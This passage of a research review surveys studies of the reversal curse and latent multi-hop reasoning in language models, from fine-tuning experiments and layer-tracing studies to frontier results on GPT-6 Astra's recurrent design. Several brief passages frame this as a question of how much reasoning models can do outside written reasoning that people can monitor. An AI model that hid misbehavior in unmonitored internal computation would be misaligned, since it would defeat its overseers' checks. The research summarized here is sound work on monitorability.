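A model does not need a two-way association to pass a reverse multiple-choice question. If it has learned "A is B" and A is among the options, it can start from each option and see which one leads to B. In symbols, it picks the option a with the highest

P(B | a)

An open reverse question requires P(A | B) instead, and training on "A is B" may have left that unchanged. In the four-token table, after one training step on "A then B", the probability of B is 0.48 after A and 0.25 after C or D. Comparing these numbers identifies A as the right option, even though the row for B has not changed. An open question gives the model only B, while a multiple-choice question also lists the options whose rows it can compare.

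This explanation fits Lin and colleagues' results. A model trained on name-first facts can recall the description for each name and choose the name that matches. A model trained on description-first facts can't get from the names to their descriptions, so it guesses. A two-way association would have let the model succeed in both cases. The second model does link descriptions to names, because it uses that link to answer open questions, but it does not seem to use it when choosing from a list of names.

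Neither study tested this explanation of the WikiProfile results, which is inferred from the two together. Lin and colleagues instead conclude from the success with name-first facts that models can understand A and B to be equivalent. Applying the explanation to WikiProfile also assumes that frontier models work like smaller fine-tuned ones, and that the same mechanism covers facts about places, dates and works. The second assumption has some support, since Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern with invented book titles and plots.

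### How thinking recovers reversed facts

Thinking raised GPT-5's recall of encoded facts by 12 points on direct questions and 19 on reverse ones, which narrowed the gap from 9 points to 2. It also narrowed the gap in the other strong models, but not in Gemini 2.5 Flash or the Gemma 3 family. The Gemma models are not specially trained to think, and prompting them to reason made correct answers less consistent.

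Calderon and colleagues argue that thinking mainly helps a model find facts it has already stored. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that the models had stored but did not know without thinking, and less than 20 percent of the facts they had not stored.

Written reasoning could recover a reversed fact by the same forward check. Asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk, a model could list bands from Manchester and recall where each one first played. Once it writes "Oasis", the reverse question becomes a direct one. This would explain why thinking helps most with reverse questions, and why that help depends on encoding, since the check uses the direction that the encoding test measures. Like the explanation for multiple choice, this is an inference the study did not test.

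*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect support. It examines why reasoning helps with simple factual questions that need no intermediate steps, using Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3 models that can answer with reasoning on or off. The written reasoning tended to list candidate answers, recall related facts or describe a plan for searching, and rarely contained a logical derivation. The study did not sort its questions by direction, so the results cannot show whether listing candidates helps more with reversed ones.

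They also found that extra text improved accuracy even when it contained no reasoning. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think" repeated to the same length, accuracy rose from 20.6 percent without reasoning to 26.2 percent on one set of questions, and from 45.7 to 55.4 percent on another. The extra tokens apparently let the network do more computation. The model might therefore recall some reversed facts without writing out candidate answers, although it could still be comparing candidates internally.

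Related facts also helped. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from the model's reasoning, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and gave the model the rest with reasoning turned off. It did better with these facts than with meaningless text of similar length. For example, it failed to name the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning but succeeded when given a list of the first nine. The list led up to the answer, much as GPT-4 could find a Bible verse by reciting from its number. The model did not propose a name and then check it.

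Checking candidates works only if the model recalls the right facts about them. When every fact in the reasoning was correct, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 41.4 percent of the first set of questions correctly, compared with 26.4 percent when at least one was false. Hard questions lead to both more false facts and more wrong answers, which explains much of this difference, but a smaller difference remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared answers to the same question. The sentence about Xavier Pendleton is an extreme case, in which the model invented a fact that confirmed the wrong candidate.

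Thinking might help models recall more facts than these scores suggest. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) found that, by default, reasoning models don't reason as well as they can when recalling facts. Telling them to think step by step helped on trivia questions, although they don't need this instruction for mathematics. Reinforcement learning improved their recall further.

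### A test that could settle the question

WikiProfile cannot show whether frontier models can reverse facts they learned in only one order. It defines a question's direction by a single Wikipedia passage, but other training documents may have stated the same fact in the opposite order. The 9-point gap could reflect a severe reversal curse that affects only facts that appear in one order in the training text, or a mild one that affects most facts.

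None of the studies cited here ran a controlled test in which a 2026 frontier model was taught synthetic facts in one order and then asked about them in reverse. The closest evidence comes from Qwen 3.5 4B, a much smaller recent model. After fine-tuning on facts in one order, it answered at most 3 percent of reverse questions correctly.

Such a test could also distinguish a two-way association from a forward check. Half of the facts would put the name first and half the description. Before showing any options, researchers would measure whether the description raised the log-probability of the right name, as a two-way association should. They would then give the model multiple-choice questions and disrupt its internal activity as it read each name, so that it could no longer retrieve the matching description. Its accuracy on name-first facts would fall to chance if it had been checking the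 options forwards, but it should still choose correctly if it had a separate link from description to name.

The same facts could test whether models answer reversed questions by proposing candidates and checking them while thinking. Researchers could put some of the invented people in a small group whose members the model can list, such as the crew of one ship, and leave the others unconnected. If the explanation is right, the model should recover reversed facts about the crew much more often than facts about the others, because it cannot check a name it never generates.

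## Combining two facts learned separately in training

Suppose a model trains on two invented facts in separate documents: Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in Showing. It then has to answer a two-hop question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" The question doesn't mention Hay, the bridge entity, so the model has to get that name from the first fact before it can use the second. A model that writes out its steps can answer, "The person Russ is married to, Hay, was born in Showing," but one that has to answer directly must produce "Showing" without first writing "Hay".

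The example comes from *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024), whose first version called the failure to answer such questions directly the "two-hop curse". The paper examines how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down. People can check written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but they can't easily check the computation inside a network. If models could not combine even two facts internally, they would probably have to write out the complex planning needed to cause serious harm.

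Balesni and colleagues invented 693 couples like Russ and Hay, and their fine-tuning data included both facts about every couple. For 450 couples, it also included the two-hop question, answered both with and without written steps, so that the models could learn how to combine facts. Each question and answer had 30 wordings, which made 68,580 examples in total. They then tested the models on the two-hop questions about the other 243 couples.

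When fine-tuned, Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o all learned the single facts almost perfectly. They did well on two-hop questions, which require combining two of those facts, when they wrote out their steps, but stayed at chance when they had to answer directly.

Accuracy can miss partial learning, so the researchers also compared Llama's and Qwen's loss on the right answers with their loss on the same answers shuffled among the questions. The two losses were nearly identical throughout training, so the models had not become noticeably more likely to give Showing as the birthplace of Russ's spouse. Llama's direct answers were at chance whether or not its training data included the two-hop examples.

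### Conditions that change the result

Llama 3 8B scored above chance without writing out intermediate steps when every training document gave both facts about a couple, one after the other. It also scored above chance when facts about three other couples came between the two facts. With ten other couples in between, accuracy fell to chance, although the loss was still lower than for shuffled answers.

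The model may have succeeded because it learned the combined fact during training, rather than by combining two facts when it answered. Balesni and colleagues point out that when "Showing" comes after "Russ" in a document, ordinary next-token training teaches the model to predict "Showing" directly from "Russ".

Llama also scored above chance, with no fine-tuning, when the prompt contained both facts among facts about ten other couples. The attention mechanism can then use both facts at once. However, not every model can combine facts given in the prompt. In a 2026 addition to *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu tested models with up to 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens. The prompt had seven short sentences: three birth years, three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, and a question. None of the models reliably beat the 33.3 percent expected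 from guessing.

The most informative condition combined a synthetic fact with a natural one. Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 17 small sets of facts that linked fictional people to real things, such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala". They then asked two-hop questions, which referred to the real things without naming them, such as who created Nadia's favorite programming language. The model recalled more than 99 percent of the new facts and correctly answered about 65 percent of the questions when they named the real thing, but it answered roughly 20 percent of the two-hop questions correctly when it did not write out intermediate steps.

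No document could have linked this invented woman to Martin Odersky, the creator of Scala, so the model must have combined the two facts internally. The loss was also well below the loss on shuffled answers, so lucky guesses do not explain the result. The experiment shows that a language model can do latent two-hop reasoning, though it used less than a third of the natural facts it knew.

Balesni and colleagues conclude that models can combine two separately learned facts as long as one of them is natural. But they tested only cases in which the synthetic fact came first and the natural fact second. Research on how networks carry out the two steps suggests that the opposite order would be harder.

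### Looking up one fact after another

To answer a two-hop question in a single forward pass, a transformer has to find the bridge entity in one layer and look up the second fact in a later one. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) traced this process in six models, using questions about real facts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They excluded questions that a model could answer from only part of the prompt, for example from "The spouse of Imagine is".

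To find out what a layer had worked out, they copied its internal state at one word into a different prompt, which led the model to describe whatever the state represented. If the model then wrote about John Lennon, they concluded that the state contained him. When a model answered correctly, the process usually had three stages:

1. In the early layers, the state at the word "Imagine" came to represent John Lennon.
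2. In the middle layers, attention carried this information to the last word of the prompt.
3. In later layers, the state at the last word came to represent Yoko Ono.

The table gives the average layer at which each stage first appeared in correct answers:

| Model | Total layers | Bridge entity found | Information moved | Answer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 15.5 | 16.9 |
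| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.1 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 11.2 | 13.5 |

This sequence can fail even if the model has learned both facts. Suppose the network stores the name of Lennon's spouse only in layer 10 but does not identify Lennon until layer 15. By then, the computation has passed layer 10 and can't go back. If the model writes "John Lennon", however, the name becomes part of its input and passes through all the layers, including layer 10.

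Biran and colleagues also examined questions that a model got wrong even though it knew both facts. They could still detect the bridge entity in 41 to 78 percent of these cases, so the failure often came after the first step. In Llama 3 8B's failures, the bridge entity appeared at layer 11.9 on average, three layers later than in its successes, while information started moving to the last word at layer 7.5. But in two of the six models, the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier in failures than in successes, so delay can't be the only cause.

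They also copied the state from a later layer back into an earlier one and let the network continue from there, so that the layers in between processed it again. This produced the right answer in 32 to 66 percent of the failed cases, depending on the model and which word's state they copied. But they counted a case as a success if any pair of layers worked, and a 40-layer model has 780 such pairs. The result shows that the information was often recoverable, but not that a particular delay caused each failure.

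Balesni and colleagues tested whether putting the facts in the right layers would be enough for the model to combine them. They argued that if storage order were the only problem, facts placed at random would be in the right order about half the time, so accuracy should be around 50 percent instead of at chance. They trained Llama's layers 0 to 12 on the marriages and layers 12 to 24 on the birthplaces, then trained all the layers on two-hop examples. The loss on direct answers fell slightly but stayed close to chance. This training also weakened the model's recall of single facts, so the experiment was not a clean test of storage order.

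They also tried to train the first step directly. At layer 10 of Llama's 32 layers, they added a training signal that pushed the state at the end of a phrase like "Russ's spouse" either to predict the word "Hay" or to resemble the embedding of "Hay". The model learned to do this for the couples in its two-hop examples but not for the test couples, and its direct answers did not improve. Because the model still could not find the bridge entity in the test questions, the experiment gives little evidence about whether it could have completed the second step.

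### Very long training

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, found that much longer training can teach a transformer to combine some facts but not others. They trained small eight-layer models from scratch on artificial facts about 2,000 entities, with 20 facts for each. They used only 95 percent of these facts in the two-hop training examples, which combine two facts, so the other 5 percent appeared only on their own.

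After about 14,000 training steps, the model had fitted its training data but correctly answered at most 9.2 percent of new combinations of the first group of facts. Accuracy on these combinations approached 100 percent only after around 50 times as many steps, a kind of late improvement that researchers call grokking. Even after 2 million steps, the model had not learned to combine the facts that had appeared only on their own.

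Wang and colleagues explain both results by where the trained network stored its facts. The network found the bridge entity in its lower layers and looked up the second fact in its upper layers, so the second fact also had to be stored in the upper layers. Training on two-hop examples led the network to store this copy. A fact that never came second in such an example was stored only in the lower layers, where the network couldn't use it for the second step.

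The same explanation accounts for the slow improvement. With 7.2 two-hop examples for each fact, a model that memorizes all the facts and examples stores 1 + 7.2 = 8.2 items per fact. Storing each fact once in the lower layers and once in the upper ones takes at most two. Weight decay gradually favors the solution that stores less, and the advantage grows with the number of two-hop examples per fact. With 18 examples per fact, the model reached 96.7 percent on new combinations before it had finished fitting its training data.

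Comparing two facts was easier for the model than chaining them. The comparison task was to identify, for example, which of two entities was younger. The model can retrieve both ages at the same time, in the same layers, so one copy of each fact is enough. After very long training, it made correct comparisons even with facts that had appeared in training only on their own.

These results help explain why the models in Balesni and colleagues' experiment failed. The facts about the 243 test couples never appeared in two-hop training examples, so they were like the 5 percent that Wang and colleagues' model never learned to combine. Balesni and colleagues also trained for only one pass, with one two-hop fact for every two single facts. They acknowledge that this ratio may have been too low for the models to learn the general method. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, however, a higher ratio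 did not help the model combine facts that appeared only on their own.

Letting the layers share weights should help, because a fact stored once would then be available at both steps. Wang and colleagues found that a design of this kind did help models combine facts that had appeared only on their own. But their models were trained to predict only the answer, whereas language models are trained to predict every token. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) trained models on every token and tested them on bridge entities that had appeared in no two-hop example. A standard transformer and a looped one, which runs the same layers repeatedly, answered almost none of the questions. Zhang and Chen then designed a looped model that passes the bridge entity to the second loop as if it were a new input token. Two of its three variants were almost perfect when trained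 only on answers, but accuracy rose and then declined when they were trained on every token.

### The order in which the ability develops

Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, trained a similar model and tested the first and second facts separately. The ability developed in three stages:

1. The model memorized the single facts and the two-hop training examples.
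2. It answered new two-hop questions if both facts had taken part in other two-hop examples.
3. It answered questions whose first fact had appeared only on its own, as long as the second had taken part in two-hop examples.

The model never learned to answer two-hop questions whose second fact had appeared only on its own in training. To check this, Ye and colleagues left out every two-hop training example that used certain facts as the second step. The model could still use those facts as the first step but failed whenever it needed them as the second.

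The first step is easier because the model reads from left to right. In this artificial data, each question gave the subject, then the first relation, then the second. After reading "Russ, spouse", the model is in the same state whether or not the text then mentions a birthplace. Training on the first fact alone therefore also trains the first step of the two-hop question, but training on the second fact alone does not train the second step in this way. The benefit may be smaller in an English question such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", which mentions the second relation before the first. Even in the artificial data, the third stage appeared when 80 percent of the facts were used in two-hop examples, but not at 50 or 30 percent.

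A model can find the bridge entity and still fail to answer a two-hop question. During the first stage, before the model could answer new two-hop questions, Ye and colleagues could already read the bridge entity from its internal state in 92.1 percent of cases where the first fact had been used in two-hop examples. In the later stages, the model came to represent the same entity more consistently across questions. Biran and colleagues also found many failures in which the bridge entity was present but the answer was wrong. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) likewise notes that higher layers often fail to use a bridge entity that the model has found.

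Ye and colleagues warn that large language models contain much richer knowledge than their small model and may work differently. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, used text somewhat closer to ordinary language. They pre-trained models on English biographies modeled on Allen-Zhu and Li's, adding a friend and an enemy for each person. They might ask a model when someone's closest friend was born.

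Without special training, the models answered about 97 percent of the single-fact questions but only about 1 percent of the two-hop ones. Karmim and colleagues added combined facts about some of the people to the pre-training text in various formats. The best mixture raised two-hop accuracy for new questions about those people to 76 percent. For people who had appeared only in single facts, accuracy stayed at 1 or 2 percent in every version. Combined sentences that always named the bridge entity did not raise accuracy even for the people they described, perhaps because the model never had to find the bridge entity itself.

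The models had fewer than a billion weights, so the result may not apply to frontier models. But it may explain why Llama could use a natural fact about Scala as its second step. Pre-training text probably refers to Scala in many indirect ways and then mentions its creator, which would give the model practice that it lacks with a newly taught fact. None of these studies tested this explanation. A synthetic second fact would be a good test, since the model would have had no such practice with it.

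Chaining more than two facts is even harder. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) found that the training data a small model needs grows exponentially with the number of facts in the chain, while the number of layers it needs grows linearly.

### When a fact changes

Researchers found a similar problem when they tried to update facts in existing models. Two benchmarks, MQuAKE from 2023 and RippleEdits from 2024, test whether changing a fact also changes the answers that depend on it. If a developer teaches a model that someone is now a citizen of Japan, the model should also give a new answer when asked to name the head of state of that person's country. On both benchmarks, editing methods often changed the fact but not the dependent answers.

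Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, repeated the MQuAKE test on newer models. After fine-tuning, the models recalled 97 to 100 percent of the changed facts, but the three smaller models answered only 30 percent of the two-hop questions in which the changed fact came first. Many wrong answers were the bridge entity, such as "Japan" instead of Japan's head of state.

Shi argues that fine-tuning teaches the model to say "Japan" but does not make its internal state resemble the one it has after reading "Japan", which is what the second step needs. To correct this, Shi added a term to the training loss:

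‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

Here h is the model's state at the end of a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of Lena Hart", and e is the original model's state at the word "Japan" in the sentence "This is about Japan". Both come from the same layer, and the term is zero when they match. A second term kept the model's states for other people unchanged. The training data contained no two-hop questions.

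The table gives accuracy on these questions in percent. The first column of results is for the original models, with the facts they had learned in pre-training:

| Model | Original facts | Changed facts, ordinary fine-tuning | Changed facts, Shi's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 54 | 30 | 71 |
| Llama 3 8B | 51 | 30 | 62 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 52 | 30 | 63 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 61 | 38 | 78 |

The method also raised Llama 3 8B's score from 17 to 49 percent on Balesni and colleagues' questions about fictional people and real things. The model scored 67 percent when the question named the real thing.

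Accuracy depended mostly on the choice of target. When Shi instead trained the state to match the vector that makes the model output the new entity's name, or the name's input embedding, accuracy on the MQuAKE questions stayed between 22 and 27 percent. Those targets resemble the ones in Balesni and colleagues' failed attempt to train the first step. This is good evidence that a model can find a bridge entity in a form that lets it output the name but not look up another fact about the entity. However, the evidence comes from a single preprint. In all these tests the model had already learned the second fact, so the method has not been shown to combine two synthetic facts.

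### What the two failures share

A two-hop question uses each fact in the direction the model learned it. The model was trained to produce Hay from Russ and Showing from Hay, and answering the question takes those same two steps. A lack of practice in predicting A from B explains much of the reversal curse, but it can't explain this failure.

The four-token table nevertheless fails in both cases, as expected from Zhu and colleagues' proof. Training on "A then B" and "B then C" raises the score of B after A and the score of C after B, but, as with reversal, it doesn't raise the score of the untrained pair, C after A. The first training step even lowers that score, because C is a wrong answer after A in the training data.

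The two failures may also share a cause in larger networks. Balesni and colleagues suggest that a model may represent the name "Hay" differently when it learns to output it than when it reads it in a question. Wang and Sun attribute the reversal curse to the same mismatch. Shi's results support this explanation for two-hop questions, because bringing the two representations closer improved the answers without training on the combined facts.

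Adding the missing sentences to the training text is much less practical for two-hop questions than for reversals, because each fact needs only one reversed sentence but can combine with many other facts. Wang and colleagues' 40,000 artificial facts would need 40,000 reversed sentences, while the same facts form 800,000 two-hop chains. A model does not have to train on every chain, but in these experiments it did need training examples that used each fact as the second step.

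Written reasoning helps more directly with two-hop questions than with reverse questions, because the model can start from Russ and use both facts in the direction it learned them. To answer a reverse question, the model may first have to think of the right candidate.

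## Combining well-known facts as models grow

Models are better at combining natural facts than synthetic ones, and the strongest models have improved at it quickly. Without writing out any steps, GPT-4 (released in 2023) correctly answers about a tenth of one set of two-hop questions, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro (late 2025) correctly answers more than half. Natural facts are harder to test fairly, though, because a question's subject and answer may have appeared together in the training data.

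### Ruling out shortcuts

In the question "Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born?", the bridge entity is 1984 and the answer is the United States. But Johansson is American, and many documents mention her and the United States together, so a model could get from her name to the answer without working out the year. It could also ignore her name and guess the United States because that is a common answer to questions about countries.

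The example comes from *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024), in which Yang, Kassner and colleagues tried to remove both shortcuts. They searched about 4.8 billion public documents and dropped every question whose subject and answer appeared in the same document. They also dropped questions with giveaway names, such as those that depend on knowing which country the University of Washington is in. To catch guessing, they took the subject out of each question, for example by replacing Johansson's name with "the person". If a model still gave the right answer, they did not count that question for that model.

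The search could only approximate the training data of commercial models, because developers keep that data private. The search still made a large difference, as models scored about three times as high on a similar set of questions without these precautions.

Yang and colleagues tested 41 models and counted only questions for which a model knew both single facts. The results for the two best models depended almost entirely on the bridge entity:

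| Model | Bridge entity is a country | Bridge entity is a year | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.6 | 6.7 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4o | 84.5 | 5.7 | 7.6 |

All figures are percentages. A typical country question asks for the national anthem of the country where a certain university is located. The overall scores are low because 96 percent of the test's 7,232 questions link two facts through a year, and only 166 link them through a country. Evans's question about Taylor Swift and the Nobel Prize in Literature belongs to the largest group of year questions.

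Yang and colleagues suspect that training text more often presents facts about countries together or already combined, which would train models to use those facts as a second step. In a smaller model, Mistral 7B, they also detected the bridge entity in the internal state more often when it was a country than a year.

Larger models did only slightly better in these tests. On questions where both models could produce the individual facts, GPT-4o beat the smaller GPT-4o mini by 6.7 percentage points, and Gemini 1.5 Pro beat Gemini 1.5 Flash by 2.4. GPT-4o scored 92.8 percent when it could write out its steps. At the end of 2024, there was good evidence that models could combine some natural facts internally, but little evidence that making them larger would extend this ability to most other facts.

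### Longer chains in newer models

In January 2026, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt published results from a new set of questions that joined facts through numbers. The first fact in each question is a whole number, such as an element's atomic number or the age at which someone died. The number is then used to look up an unrelated fact. One question asks who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of technetium. Three-hop questions, which need three facts, add another step, such as finding the winner's date of birth or a state's motto.

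Greenblatt relied on the oddness of these combinations to prevent shortcuts and did not search training text for them. He also chose questions with many possible answers, so that always giving the most common answer would score below 5 percent. He avoided phrases such as "the 17th US president", which a model may treat as another name for Andrew Johnson. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7 percent of the single questions correctly, and 96.8 percent of the chains when it could reason in writing, so knowledge of the facts was not the obstacle, at least for that model.

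Without written steps, the models gave the right answer to the following percentages of questions:

| Model | Two-hop | Three-hop |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60 | 34 |

No model did much better than chance on four-hop questions, which is a sharper fall than the shorter chains would suggest. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy drops by a bit less than half when a chain goes from two facts to three. If a fourth fact reduced accuracy by the same proportion, the model would still get about 19 percent right.

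The limit seems to come from recalling the facts rather than from chaining them together. When Greenblatt put tables of all the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated the problem, Opus 4.5 correctly answered every two-hop and three-hop question and more than 75 percent of four-hop questions. The model can do four lookups in one pass through its layers if the facts are in context, but apparently not if it also has to retrieve each fact from its weights.

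The table's scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro were measured with filler tokens, extra tokens with no useful content. Greenblatt added a count from 1 to 300 after each question. On two-hop questions, this raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 46 to 60 percent and Opus 4's from 17 to 31 percent. On three-hop questions, it raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 18 to 34 percent and Opus 4's from 5 to 7 percent.

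Each filler token gives the network another run through its layers before it answers. These runs can't send a result back to an earlier layer, so they don't help when the second fact is stored too low in the network. The benefit from filler therefore suggests that many failures have another cause, and the extra runs may give the network more chances to find the bridge entity early enough to retrieve the second fact.

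These scores are somewhat uncertain because Google does not let users turn off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning. To discourage reasoning, Greenblatt supplied the beginning of the model's reply, showed it 20 examples of immediate answers and limited its output to 20 tokens. If the service returned any reasoning, he marked the answer wrong. The model could still have reasoned without the service reporting it, and he put the chance that something like this had greatly inflated its scores at a bit under 10 percent. Its failure on four-hop questions is evidence against hidden reasoning, which should have helped with those too.

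The choice of facts also matters. Limiting two-hop questions to facts that Greenblatt expected models to know especially well raised Opus 4's score from 31 to 52 percent but lowered Gemini 3 Pro's from 60 to 53. Scores have not improved with every new release, as Opus 4 did better than its successor, Opus 4.5. Greenblatt did not establish why.

### A forecast from 2023

Greenblatt's results also bear on a January 2023 forecast by the researcher Leo Gao, who predicted that language models would keep struggling to combine facts without a chain of thought. He turned the prediction into two questions on Manifold, a prediction market, about what models could do by 2026. The easier one was whether a model could add the atomic number of uranium to the mathematician Euler's age at death. The harder one was whether it could name the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number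 of faces on a cube.

Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro got the sum right in all 128 attempts. On the harder question, Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 80 percent of the time with filler tokens and 20 percent without, while Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 failed every time. Greenblatt concluded that Gao had been wrong on both counts. He had put worked examples in the prompt to keep Gemini from reasoning, and he conceded that the original terms probably did not allow them. He later found a prompt for the harder question that did not need them.

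The sum is a weaker test of chaining than it looks, because a model can recall uranium's number and Euler's age at the same time, in the same layers, and then add them. Comparing two facts has the same structure, and small models trained on artificial facts also did better at this than at chaining. For the harder question, the model must finish the sum before it can look up the element. On a larger set of similar questions, Gemini 3 Pro scored 89.0 percent on sums but 36.0 percent when it had to convert the sum into an element. Opus 4.5 scored 85.7 and 7.3 percent. Gao's prediction failed in both cases, but much more clearly for facts that a model can recall at the same time.

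### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, Rohan Subramani compared two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, on questions he wrote himself. He told the models to answer immediately, and OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens for any answer. The most useful part of his test is a question to which he added one step at a time.

In its shortest form, the model starts from Belgrade. It has to identify the inventor whose name the city's international airport bears, count the letters in his surname, and name the element with that atomic number. The next version replaces "Belgrade" with a description, the national capital farthest downstream on the Danube. The third replaces the Danube with the longest river flowing through Ulm, and the last replaces Ulm with the city where Albert Einstein was born. Accuracy is in percent:

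| Starting point | Attempts per model | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 20 | 100 | 30 |
| The Danube | 50 | 70 | 0 |
| Ulm | 50 | 62 | 4 |
| Einstein's birth city | 20 | 20 | 0 |

Subramani estimates that Astra can handle about four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly obscure, compared with two or three for Sol. In the last row, adding one well-known fact, Einstein's birthplace, cut Astra's accuracy by two thirds, which suggests that the drop came from the length of the chain and not from a gap in knowledge. Astra's remaining 20 percent may even be guessing. Surname lengths fall in a narrow range, which leaves perhaps ten plausible elements, so four right answers in 20 attempts is not clearly better than educated guessing.

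Astra did better on another of his questions, which asks for the most famous physicist whose first name begins with the same three letters as the grain used to make sake. It answered correctly every time, while Sol never did. Astra still got every attempt right when the question described sake as Japan's national drink and identified Japan by its flag. Neither model ever decoded a message written in an unfamiliar code.

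Subramani wrote only 24 prompts, which he presents as a way to build intuition rather than a systematic benchmark. Twenty or 50 attempts give a fair estimate of how often a model solves one question, but provide little evidence about other questions of the same length. He also did not search any training text for shortcuts. The results are still notably consistent, since Astra never did worse than Sol on any prompt.

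*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) reports a larger comparison of models on 37 benchmarks, all answered without a chain of thought. On one, called n-hop lookup, the earlier OpenAI model GPT-5.5 scored 63 percent, while Astra scored 100 percent, even on chains of ten steps. The task's name suggests that the model looks up each link in its prompt, as Opus 4.5 did with Greenblatt's tables. If so, the result shows that Astra can follow a long chain in context, but not that it can recall ten facts in a row from its weights.

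### Size, training or repeated layers

Astra may differ from earlier models in its size, its training and the way it uses its layers. OpenAI has not published a comparison that changes only one of these factors, so outsiders can't say how much each contributed.

The last difference has attracted the most attention because it is directly relevant to two-hop questions. In a design called recurrent depth, or a looped transformer, the network runs the same block of layers more than once before it produces a token. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka gives the example of Nanbeige 4.2, a small open model that runs its 22 layers twice. This gives it the computing depth of a 44-layer network, but it stores weights for only 22 layers.

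A second pass could help when a network identifies the bridge entity too late to use the second fact. If this model identifies the bridge entity at layer 15 but stores the second fact only in layer 10, the bridge entity is available when layer 10 runs again, as the 32nd step of the computation. An ordinary 44-layer network would have just as many steps, but it would need a copy of the second fact somewhere above layer 15.

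The news site The Information first reported that Astra uses this design. According to Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...*, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues replied that the company had limited its use of the technique. Pachocki promised to share more about the architecture later. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026) reproduces his statement that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

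OpenAI has therefore acknowledged limited use of recurrent depth but has not given the number of passes. The post that reproduces Pachocki's statement includes a guess of three or four, based only on his words. The number varies widely among published looped models. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* lists one that trained with up to 32 passes and ran with 64, but the largest, with 20 billion weights, uses two.

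If Pachocki's bound is right, extra depth alone is unlikely to explain the improvement. In a further test, described in *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* (2026), models had to track a series of small additions to several variables and give a final value without writing any intermediate steps. The number of additions at which Astra succeeded half the time was about four times Sol's and seven times GPT-4's. According to the post, this result proves nothing by itself. It does show that Astra's advantage extends to step-by-step computation that needs no stored facts, and that its advantage over GPT-4 is several times larger than the stated difference in depth.

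Subramani suggests that repeating layers may help more than expected from the added depth alone, because the network can retrieve facts stored in its early layers several times. This fits the example above, but he calls it a hypothesis, and nobody outside OpenAI can run Astra with fewer passes to check it.

Repeated layers also can't fully explain why models have improved at combining facts, unless other developers have used them without disclosing it. Gemini 3 Pro scored about six times as high as GPT-4 on Greenblatt's two-hop questions, and there is no public report that it reuses layers. Raschka argues that repeating layers has much the same effect as making a model larger, since both add computation before each token.

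Model size is a plausible cause, but its effect is hard to isolate. In 2024, larger models did only slightly better than smaller ones in the same family, and developers do not publish the sizes of their frontier models. Opus 4 did better than Opus 4.5 on this task, so a newer model with better general abilities can be worse at it.

OpenAI credits better pre-training. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) writes that it has made models much smarter even when they do not reason in words. Subramani finds this unsatisfying because it gives no mechanism. It does not explain how a model retrieves five facts in sequence when it answers a five-hop question. Better pre-training may give a model more practice at using each fact as a second step, so that it also stores copies of the facts in its upper layers. That would match what happened in small models trained on artificial facts, but nobody has looked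 for such copies in Astra or Gemini 3 Pro.

### Why newly learned facts may be different

None of these results shows that a frontier model can combine two facts it has just learned. GPT-4o correctly answered 84.5 percent of Yang and colleagues' questions about real-world facts when the bridge entity was a country. But when Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on pairs of synthetic facts in the same year, it stayed at chance on the two-hop questions.

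Many of the facts in Greenblatt's and Subramani's questions are well known, although some are fairly obscure. The encyclopedias, textbooks, tables and quizzes in training text give technetium's atomic number, sometimes with the name first and sometimes with the number first. A model that had learned such facts only from name to number would have to reverse one in the middle of any chain that goes from a number to an element. Documents also refer to well-known facts indirectly, which is the kind of practice the second step seems to need. A fact taught through a few hundred fine-tuning sentences appears in these varied forms only if someone writes them in.

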